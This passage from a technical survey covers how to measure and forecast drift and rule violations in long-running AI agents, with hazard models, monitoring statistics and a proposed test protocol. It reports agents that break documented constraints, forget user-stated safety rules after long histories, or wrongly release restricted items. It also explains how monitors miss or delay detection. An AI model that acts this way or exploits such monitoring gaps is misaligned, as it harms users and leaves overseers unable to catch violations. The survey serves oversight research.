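for some λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1, the divergence ends up within 2 nats of D*, however long the conversation. But the condition that λ is below 1 already assumes that departures from D* shrink, so the equation can't show that drift is bounded. Dongre and colleagues offer it as a way to interpret their data, not as a universal proof.

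The data come from two kinds of conversation. In one, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, academic tone, 100 to 200 words) while new messages pushed it to be more conversational or add personal anecdotes. In the other, τ-bench conversations of about ten turns, the model under test played the customer, not the agent, and the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Another model, o1, scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fit the customer's profile and goal. The table averages the τ-bench results over all turns.

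| Model playing the customer | KL, no reminders | KL, reminders | Judge's score, no reminders | Judge's score, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

KL divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range without reminders. Reminders lowered it by 6% to 12% and raised the judge's scores by 16% to 27%, so KL divergence reflected only part of the improvement in those scores.

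Dongre and colleagues estimated the equilibria by fitting a line to the turn-to-turn change in divergence as a function of the current divergence. A negative slope means high values tend to fall. The line crosses zero at the equilibrium, which was 14.8 nats for LLaMA 3.1 70B and 20.4 for the 8B model. With reminders, the 8B model's equilibrium fell to 17.6, but the 70B model's rose to 15.7.

A negative slope is weak evidence of a restoring force. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw with a mean of 15, the turn after an unusually high one would on average return to 15. The fitted slope would then be −1 and the fitted equilibrium 15, with no restoring force. Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25. Another is −2.44, which would mean that each departure from equilibrium changes sign and grows by 44% at the next turn. An eight-turn conversation also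 has only seven turn-to-turn changes, and with so few points even a random walk tends to produce a negative slope.

Eight-turn runs are also too short to reveal slow growth in divergence. If divergence rose by 0.1 nats per turn, it would rise by only 0.7 nats from the first turn to the eighth, which would be invisible in data that scatter by around 4 nats, as the 70B model's did. Over 2,000 turns, it would rise by about 200 nats.

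The choice of reference also matters, as Dongre and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4.1 had the original goal, but it continued from the same conversation as the test model, so it may have adapted to earlier errors. Like a per-step limit, this method compares the test model with what the reference would do from the current point, not how far the conversation has already moved. The scale is also unclear, because the text gives GPT-4.1's divergence from itself as below 0.05 nats, but its fitted equilibrium is 1.8.

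A stable distance from the reference can still be large. An agent at 14.8 nats from its reference could always do something that the reference does once in 2.7 million tries. At 14.8 nats per turn, it would also exceed Cohen and colleagues' 20-nat budget on its second turn. The experiments are fair evidence that divergence per turn doesn't grow sharply within ten turns, but they can't rule out slow growth in long runs.

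### Persona drift in real coding sessions

Much longer sessions also show a kind of drift that levels off. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from users of two coding agents, including the one with 9,643 steps. They measured whether a model still talked like a reserved programming assistant. A model asked for its favorite language in a fresh chat might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might answer "Python".

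At various points in the session, the researchers copied the conversation, asked a test question in the copy, and then discarded it. The original session never contained the question, so one measurement could not affect the next. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap was the control's average score minus the real session's.

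Of the 23 models that continued from one long session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Across all 57 sessions, tested mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, the drift was present by the first tenth of the session and declined slightly afterward. Over 169 compactions, the average gap fell by only 0.03.

One kind of drift seems to appear early and then stop growing, and this is much better evidence for that than a ten-turn conversation. But a model that departs from its persona by admitting to liking Python may still stay inside the billing folder. Compaction hardly affected the persona here, but it sharply increased violations in the experiments on lost rules. A developer who tracked only the persona would have missed those violations, which are the more serious problem.

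The size of the drift is also uncertain. Whether the average gap was positive depended on which of five judge models scored it, though all five gave broadly similar rankings of which models drifted more. Text from unrelated coding sessions caused a similar shift, so the cause seems to be coding work in general rather than the history of a particular run. Newer models varied widely, with a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

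Ding and colleagues also found that a short reminder restored the assistant's manner. But on new tests of output format, a placebo exchange with the same structure worked just as well. Dongre and colleagues had no placebo, so some of the benefit they measured may have come from the interruption itself. The effect of an interruption probably depends on the task, since neutral text did not help the model that kept losing count in Serval's experiment.

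### Measuring drift inside the model

Developers with access to a model's weights can look for drift in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from three open-weight models while each acted as its normal self and while it played characters such as a bard, a hermit or a ghost. They subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the normal self to get a direction. A model's position along this direction measures how much it is acting as an assistant.

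In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed in their normal range while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. The further a model had moved from normal in one reply, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where the model was before. This is evidence against deviation building up slowly, at least over 15 turns. It also complicates tests on saved conversations, because the test question becomes the latest message and may pull the model back to normal.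 To reduce this risk, a test for the coding agent should look like an ordinary next request, whereas Ding and colleagues introduced their questions by asking the model to set the coding task aside.

Activations might reveal a change before the agent acts on it. But the axis measures character, and nobody has shown that its value differs when an agent is about to edit the wrong file.

### Finding the step where risk enters

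To plot deviation over a run, developers have to know when each deviation began, which is much harder than noticing that a run went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 596 records of agent runs, averaging 24 steps each. The risks in these runs come from the agents' own mistakes rather than from attacks. For example, an agent may skip a check and then send private notes to the wrong person. In one record, the agent makes up an address after a hotel lookup fails.

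Models had to judge whether a run was unsafe, identify the steps that introduced the risk, and classify the mistake in each. The F1 scores in the table range from 0 to 100, and both missed cases and false alarms lower them. "Best model" means the highest score in the main comparison, and the model that achieved it varies by row.

| Task | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
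| Find the risky steps and their broad type | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Find the risky steps and their exact type | 36.7 | 73.2 |

An answer counted as correct if it fell within three steps of the right one. This was lenient, since the resulting seven-step window covers almost 30% of an average run. More reasoning did not reliably improve scores.

Models did worse still when given only the part of a run up to its first risky action, as a live monitor would be. On an evenly balanced set of safe and unsafe records, the best score was 64.4, and most models leaned toward labeling unsafe runs safe. A developer who uses such a model to find when deviations begin may therefore date them too late, which would make the agent appear to get worse over time.

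Most of the records are synthetic. A model rewrote safe runs to insert one to three mistakes, and Wang and colleagues kept only the rewritten runs that all three annotators accepted. Real runs are probably messier. For a rule as simple as "edit only files in the billing folder", a program can identify exactly when each direct violation happens, and developers should use such a program wherever the rule allows it.

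### Repeated checks and false alarms

Each check for drift during a run can raise a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks, and a 2,000-step run allows 2,000 of them. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common industry method that repeats a test at the 5% level after every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

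A betting score, or e-process, avoids this. Suppose the reference makes an outside edit at 1% of steps, and developers want to detect an agent whose rate has risen to about 3%. The score starts at 1. The software multiplies it by 3 after each outside edit and by 0.98 (0.97/0.99) after every other step. If the agent's rate is still 1%, the score stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the run lasts and however often developers check. If the alarm is set at 20, three outside edits in the first 17 steps are enough to trigger it.

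The weakness of this score is that good behavior early in a run can offset later drift. After 1,000 steps without an outside edit, the score has shrunk to about a billionth, and the agent could then make 21 outside edits in a row without an alarm. Change-point methods such as CUSUM prevent this by stopping the score from falling below a floor. However, a false alarm then becomes almost certain in a long enough run, and designers can control only how often false alarms occur. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that designers can build CUSUM-type detectors from betting scores. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes change-point detection for streams of interactions with a language model, and adds that a detected change may invalidate earlier calibration.

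The judge can drift too. To detect this, Li had the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-graded examples. Because the examples stay the same, a change in their scores means the judge has changed. In all 60 trials, the method correctly attributed the change to a new version of the judge. Li monitored streams of separate outputs from a product, but the same method could work within a run if developers mixed already graded steps in with the agent's new ones.

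### A test for the coding agent

The protocol below uses Ding and colleagues' saved copies and control text, and adds real tools and a rule that a program can check. No one appears to have run it in full.

1. Choose 20 long jobs. Start the agent and the reference from identical copies of each project, with the same instructions and tools, and run every job five times with each.
2. Save the complete state at steps 20, 100, 300, 1,000 and 1,900. This includes the files, memory and running services as well as the record.
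3. At each saved state, make a copy and give the agent a short billing task, the same one each time, in which the easiest solution is an edit outside the folder. Let it work for 20 steps, score the result and discard the copy. The original run continues undisturbed.
4. For comparison, give the same task to agents whose instructions are followed by neutral text of the same length, and to others whose instructions are followed by an equal amount of clean work from a different project.
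5. Make a second copy of the step-300 state, which comes just before the first compaction. Force a compaction there and give the task again. Do the same after several rounds of compaction, since the full job will have about six.
6. Score the original runs as well, recording both the total number of outside edits and the number of outside files that remain altered at each step.

The comparisons help to separate causes that a single long run would mix together.

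| More outside edits in… | than in… | would point to |
|---|---|---|
| the copy from step 1,900 | the copy from step 20 | some effect of a long run |
| a record padded with neutral text | a short record | length alone |
| a record of clean work from another project | neutral text of the same length | any real coding history |
| the agent's own record | clean work of the same length | this run's history, such as earlier deviations |
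| the compacted copy | the uncompacted copy | a rule lost or weakened in the summary |

Copying a run that has reached step 1,900 lets developers run another test there in 20 steps instead of 1,920. But a hundred copies of one run share a single history, so if that run went badly, they will all reflect it. Ten copies from each of ten runs would be more informative. Developers should also compare the same runs at every point, because easy jobs finish early and the runs that reach step 1,900 may have been difficult from the start.

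Some parts of the environment are hard to copy. Developers would have to simulate customers' inboxes and other outside services, and an agent may behave differently if it notices the simulation. Developers should also let the nightly build run before scoring a copy, so that the score reflects any delayed effects, such as a script changing files outside the folder.

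## Predicting long runs from short tests

Testing an agent at step 1,900 takes time and money, so many developers will have only a clean record on short tasks when they decide how long to let it run. That record puts an upper limit on the risk of a violation in a short run. To extend the limit to a long run, developers have to assume something about how the risk changes as the run continues.

### Three hundred clean runs

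The hazard rate at step t, written hₜ, is the chance that an agent's first violation occurs at that step, given none so far. The chance of getting through a whole run without a violation is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

Suppose the coding agent completes 300 jobs of 20 steps each, or 6,000 steps in all, without an outside edit. If the hazard is a constant h per step, the probability of this record is (1 − h)⁶⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when h is about 3/6,000, or 0.0005. This is an example of the statistical rule of three, under which the upper 95% confidence limit on an event's rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without the event. An agent with a hazard of 0.0005 would make at least one outside edit in 63% of 2,000-step runs.

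That 63% depends on the hazard being constant. The tests bound only the chance of a violation in a 20-step run, which is at most about 3/300, or 1%. The table spreads this 1% over the 20 steps in different ways and continues each pattern to step 2,000.

| How the hazard changes | Hazard at step 20 | Hazard at step 2,000 | Upper limit for a 2,000-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/t | 0.014% | 0.00014% | 2% |
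| Constant | 0.05% | 0.05% | 63% |
| Rises in proportion to t | 0.095% | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| Zero until compaction at step 320, then unknown | 0 | unknown | no limit |

A record without violations can't show when violations tend to occur, so it gives no reason to prefer one row to another. More short tests don't solve this. Three thousand clean runs would lower the limit under a constant hazard to about 10%, but leave the limit under a rising hazard at nearly 100%.

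The rule of three also assumes independent trials. If the 300 runs are 30 jobs repeated ten times, and the job alone determines whether the agent goes outside the folder, the developers have only 30 independent trials. The limit for a new 20-step job then rises from 1% to about 10%.

### Does the risk of failure rise or fall?

Most of the debate about hazard concerns METR's tests of whether agents finish tasks of different lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant hazard fits these data reasonably well. Ord measured the hazard per minute a human would need for the task. A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

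If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter. A Weibull curve can fit this gap because it lets the hazard change over time. The hazard accumulated by time t is proportional to tᵏ, so the hazard is constant when k = 1, falls when k is smaller and rises when k is larger. A gap of four to six times corresponds to a k between about 0.6 and 0.8.

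Ord abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because Weibull fits put the shape parameter k below 1 for every model. k was near 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for humans. If k = 0.6 also described violations per step, the limit in the 300-run example would be 15% instead of 63%.

However, METR's curve compares different tasks and doesn't show when in a run the agent failed. Such data can show a falling hazard even if the hazard never falls within any task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a constant hazard of 1% per step, and the other half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01%. At the first step, the average hazard is about 0.5%. After 500 steps, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and the average hazard among the remaining tasks is about 0.017%. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

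Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, whatever hazard shape the METR curve suggests, tasks with a steeper hazard could have produced the same curve if they differed enough in difficulty. The curve therefore can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of a short task give some of the information needed to predict longer runs. Running a task twice doubles the accumulated hazard, and if the hazard is constant over time, so does doubling the task's length. Two runs of a one-hour task should then both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does. If the hazard rises during a task, both short runs should succeed more often than the single long run does.

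Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In an earlier release of the data, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising hazard. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise on tasks that people had actually timed. The test also assumes that difficulty is distributed the same way at every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. If long tasks were harder for agents than their human times suggest, the data would look the same as if the hazard were rising. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

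The choice of curve matters even more for rules that an agent must almost never break. Ord points out that the Weibull curve fits about as well as the one METR uses, but gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. METR says it cannot confidently measure even a 95% horizon.

### Curves for violations

Failing a task and breaking a rule are separate outcomes, and an agent can do either without the other. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that they could not finish without breaking a documented constraint. Greater persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. An agent that gives up on such a task fails but keeps the rule, so training that lowers the hazard of failure may raise the hazard of violation.

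*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored task completion and rule violations separately. In its benchmark, a user states a safety rule and later asks for the task without repeating the rule. GPT-5.5 completed 91% of tasks after a short history and 89% after a long one, so a success score alone would have shown little change. But the share of tasks it completed while breaking the rule rose from 1.0% to 12.4%. When the user restated the rule after a long history, that share was 1.0% again. This is good evidence that a short test can understate violations, although two history lengths are too few to show the shape of a hazard curve.

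Shen and colleagues define the hazard per safety-critical opportunity, a point where the agent could break the rule, rather than per step. This can change the forecast. Suppose only one 20-step job in ten gives the coding agent any reason to edit outside the folder. Then only 30 of the 300 clean runs test whether the agent obeys the rule. If a 2,000-step job has 20 opportunities, twice the density of the short jobs, the upper limit rises from 63% to 86%, even with a constant hazard per opportunity.

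They also prove that a violation is eventually certain if the hazard at each opportunity stays above values whose sum is infinite. A hazard that falls as 1/t meets this condition, but the violation can take a very long time to occur. In the first row of the earlier table, the probability of a violation passes 50% only after about 10¹⁰⁸ steps. A developer who plans for 2,000 steps therefore needs to know the size of the hazard as well as what happens in the limit.

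The largest step-by-step dataset measures when agents break a commitment, not a rule. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 versions of the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take one marshmallow at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for two. Agents took it at the first step about 6.2% of the time. After that, the hazard (the chance that an agent still waiting would take it at a given step) averaged about 0.7% per step. These figures pool models with very different patterns. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had a second, late peak for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. These are old models, and the rules allowed them to take the marshmallow, so the patterns may not carry over to forbidden actions.

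Under constant pressure, the hazard can rise within a few turns. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) challenged nine models' correct answers up to eight times, with tactics such as misleading claims and appeals to experts. The risk of a first wrong answer accelerated as the conversation went on. Sudden changes of topic raised the risk, while gradual change seemed to lower it. That apparent benefit may be partly an artifact, because only conversations that last can accumulate much gradual change.

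Serval gives a reason to plot the hazard instead of the share of runs that are still clean. That share falls even when the hazard is constant, so its decline can be mistaken for deterioration.

The hazard can also depend more on what has happened than on how many steps have passed. The earlier experiments on self-conditioning started from records that contained mistakes, but *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after correct decisions. The agents handled queues of ten requests, such as deleting old files, in which the seventh item was restricted, for example by a legal hold. The most affected model wrongly released the restricted item in 5.5% of runs when the third item was ordinary, and in 53% when the third was a similar item whose restriction had been lifted. All 13 models did worse after the correct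 precedent, some only slightly. These were small open-weight models, but the problem could affect a coding agent whose user permits one edit to a shared library at step 300.

A hazard that rises in proportion to exposure also has some theoretical support. In the model of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), an agent's chance of going n exposures without a violation falls roughly as e^(−n²/2N), where N measures how deeply the agent learned a norm beforehand. With N = 10,000, the agent has a 98% chance of no violations in 20 exposures, but a violation becomes more likely than not after about 118. Quadrupling N only doubles the number of exposures needed to reach that point.

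Some deviations never register as violations. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) reports three 1,000-step runs in which the enforcement rule never triggered, even though the agent's measured distance from its original behavior kept growing. In two of the runs, that distance passed 0.20 only around step 800. A hazard curve for the rule triggering would have stayed at zero throughout.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

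A yes-or-no count of outside edits discards information about how likely each one was. Two jobs may both end without an outside edit even though the agent had a one-in-a-billion chance of making one in the first and a 5% chance in the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to forecast behavior that no test has produced.

For each test request, they estimate p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. They then convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

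ln(1/n) = a × ψ + b

where 1/n is the fraction of requests that score at least ψ. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have a p of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1%. On a straight line, −ln p shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in n. The forecast is therefore 4.6% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. These results are good evidence that a few hundred tests can reveal more than the rule of three suggests.

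The method assumes that the highest scores follow a particular mathematical form, called a Gumbel tail, beyond the range of the data, and that the test requests come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Longer runs break the second assumption. A 2,000-step job includes situations that 20-step jobs don't, such as records with several compactions and files that the agent changed hours earlier.

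Developers could adapt the method by using saved states from long runs as the requests and estimating the chance of an outside edit in the few steps after each state. They would then be forecasting from late situations to rarer late situations, which is much closer to what Jones and colleagues tested. They would still need some long runs to supply the states.

### Calibrating against a safe policy

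Conformal methods use past data to set a limit on future errors without assuming that the errors follow a particular curve. In their basic form, they require the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the next case can be treated like those already seen. This may be true of runs of the same length on similar jobs, but it isn't true of steps 15 and 1,500 of a single run.

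*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to an agent that departs from a safe reference policy. The method limits how many times more likely the agent can be than the reference policy to take any given action. It starts with a very low limit and raises it step by step. At each step, it estimates the agent's risk from past reference actions, giving more weight to those the agent would take more often. It adds a margin for the next, unseen case and stops raising the limit before the estimate exceeds the risk the user has accepted. Like best-of-10 sampling, the method caps the largest probability ratio, not the average.

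As a rough calculation, suppose the reference has completed 300 full-length runs without a violation and the user accepts a 5% risk. The weights add up to about 300. If the largest possible weight is M, the margin for the unseen case is M/(300 + M), which is below 5% only if M is below about 16. The agent can therefore make no run more than about 16 times as likely as the reference does. If that factor is spread evenly over the steps, each action can be about 15% more likely than under the reference in a 20-step run, but only 0.14% more likely in a 2,000-step run.

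Agents trained by reinforcement learning move much farther from their base models than this. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) summed the log probability ratio between a trained agent and its base model over each run. In the trained agent's successful runs, the total reached about 228, a ratio of around 10⁹⁹ if the logarithms are natural. The individual actions were still plausible under the base model. A conformal limit on whole runs would force such an agent to behave almost exactly like the base model.

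Developers could calibrate single actions instead, which allows more freedom but gives a weaker guarantee. The method controls the average risk per action, so a limit of 0.1% allows an average of two violations in a 2,000-step job. The guarantee also assumes the mix of situations stays stable. Prinster and colleagues say developers may have to recalibrate if the mix shifts, and the agent's own work shifts it during a long job. Their experiments, which included choosing training data and designing sequences, did not involve long runs of tool use.

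An earlier approach, *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), bounds a robot's average prediction error over time even as conditions change, provided that the robot can fall back on safer behavior after enough errors. This bound is useful for a walking robot that can misjudge the ground a few times and then adjust, but a low average error doesn't make up for a single disastrous mistake, such as an agent deleting the production database.

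### Dividing the risk allowance

If developers accept a 5% chance of a violation in a whole run, they can divide it among the steps, because the chance of at least one violation never exceeds the sum of the chances at each step. In a 2,000-step run, an equal share is 0.0025% per step. To support that figure with the rule of three, they would need 120,000 test steps without a violation, or 6,000 runs of 20 steps. They would still have to assume that late steps are no riskier than early ones.

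When the length of the run is unknown, the shares can shrink over time so that the total never exceeds 5%. Making the share for step t proportional to 1/t² does this, but at step 1,500 the agent's allowance would be about one in 74 million, which almost any useful action would exceed.

It makes more sense to reserve the allowance for the points where the agent could do serious damage. If the job has 20 such points, each can be allotted 0.25%, and supporting that figure takes about 1,200 tests of such points without a failure. However, developers have to know in advance where those points are.

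### Testing at increasing lengths

Developers can also extend the horizon in stages, for example from 20 steps to 60, 200, 600 and 2,000, and test at each length before going further. This makes each extrapolation much smaller. After 300 clean runs at one length, the limit for a run three times as long is about 3% if the hazard is constant and 9% if it rises in proportion to t. Going straight from 20 steps to 2,000 gave limits of 63% and nearly 100%.

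However, a smooth curve can't predict a sudden change. The first compaction happens between steps 200 and 600, so success at step 200 is weak evidence of success at step 600. Developers should add a test stage just after any such event.

Three hundred runs at each of the five lengths take 864,000 steps in total. At ten seconds per step, that is 100 days of agent time, although many runs can proceed at once. The final stage accounts for about 70% of the total. Developers would also have to repeat at least part of the program when they change the model, the summarizer or the tools.

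### Resetting at the longest tested length

It takes fewer resources to stop each run at the longest tested length and give the rest of the job to a fresh agent. If each segment is as safe as a test run, the limit for the whole job no longer depends on how the hazard would have changed beyond the tested length. The table assumes 300 clean runs at the tested length and a 2,000-step job.

| Tested length and reset point | Segments in the job | Upper limit for the whole job | Steps of testing |
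|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 100 | 63% | 6,000 |
| 200 steps | 10 | 10% | 60,000 |
| 2,000 steps | 1 | 1% | 600,000 |

Resetting every 20 steps gives the same 63% as a constant hazard, without assuming one. If the hazard rises, this is much better than the nearly 100% without resets. If it falls as 1/t, resetting is worse, because the limit for a single run would be only 2%. *on economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that when the hazard of task failure falls, dividing a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts at the high early rate.

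After a reset, the fresh agent starts without the earlier record but inherits the altered files and a handover note, which can omit a rule just as a compaction summary can. The segments will resemble the tests only if the tests also started from half-finished projects with handover notes, such as the saved states in the protocol above. As with a sliding window, the fresh agent can't copy earlier mistakes but also loses useful information.

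A long run can also give an agent another chance to take an action it has refused. Tian and colleagues sent the same forbidden request in ten fresh sessions, each with the misleading precedent in its history. The most affected model released the item at least once in about three-quarters of cases.

Developers should measure the risk from repeated requests directly, because the same average success rate can produce different risks. If every request has a 5% chance of success in each session, about 40% of requests will succeed within ten sessions. But if one request in ten succeeds half the time and the others never do, the average is still 5%, and only about 10% will ever succeed.

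Handing over to a person avoids some of these problems but takes up that person's time. At ten seconds per step, a 200-step limit means an interruption every 33 minutes, including at night. A monitor could instead call for help only when the risk seems high. Li and colleagues built one for their eight-turn conversations. It raised an alert before 76% of failures, usually about two turns ahead, but also in 19% of the conversations that never failed. They tested it only on past conversations, so no one had acted on its warnings. To build such a monitor for a 2,000-step job, developers would also need examples of failures late in long runs.
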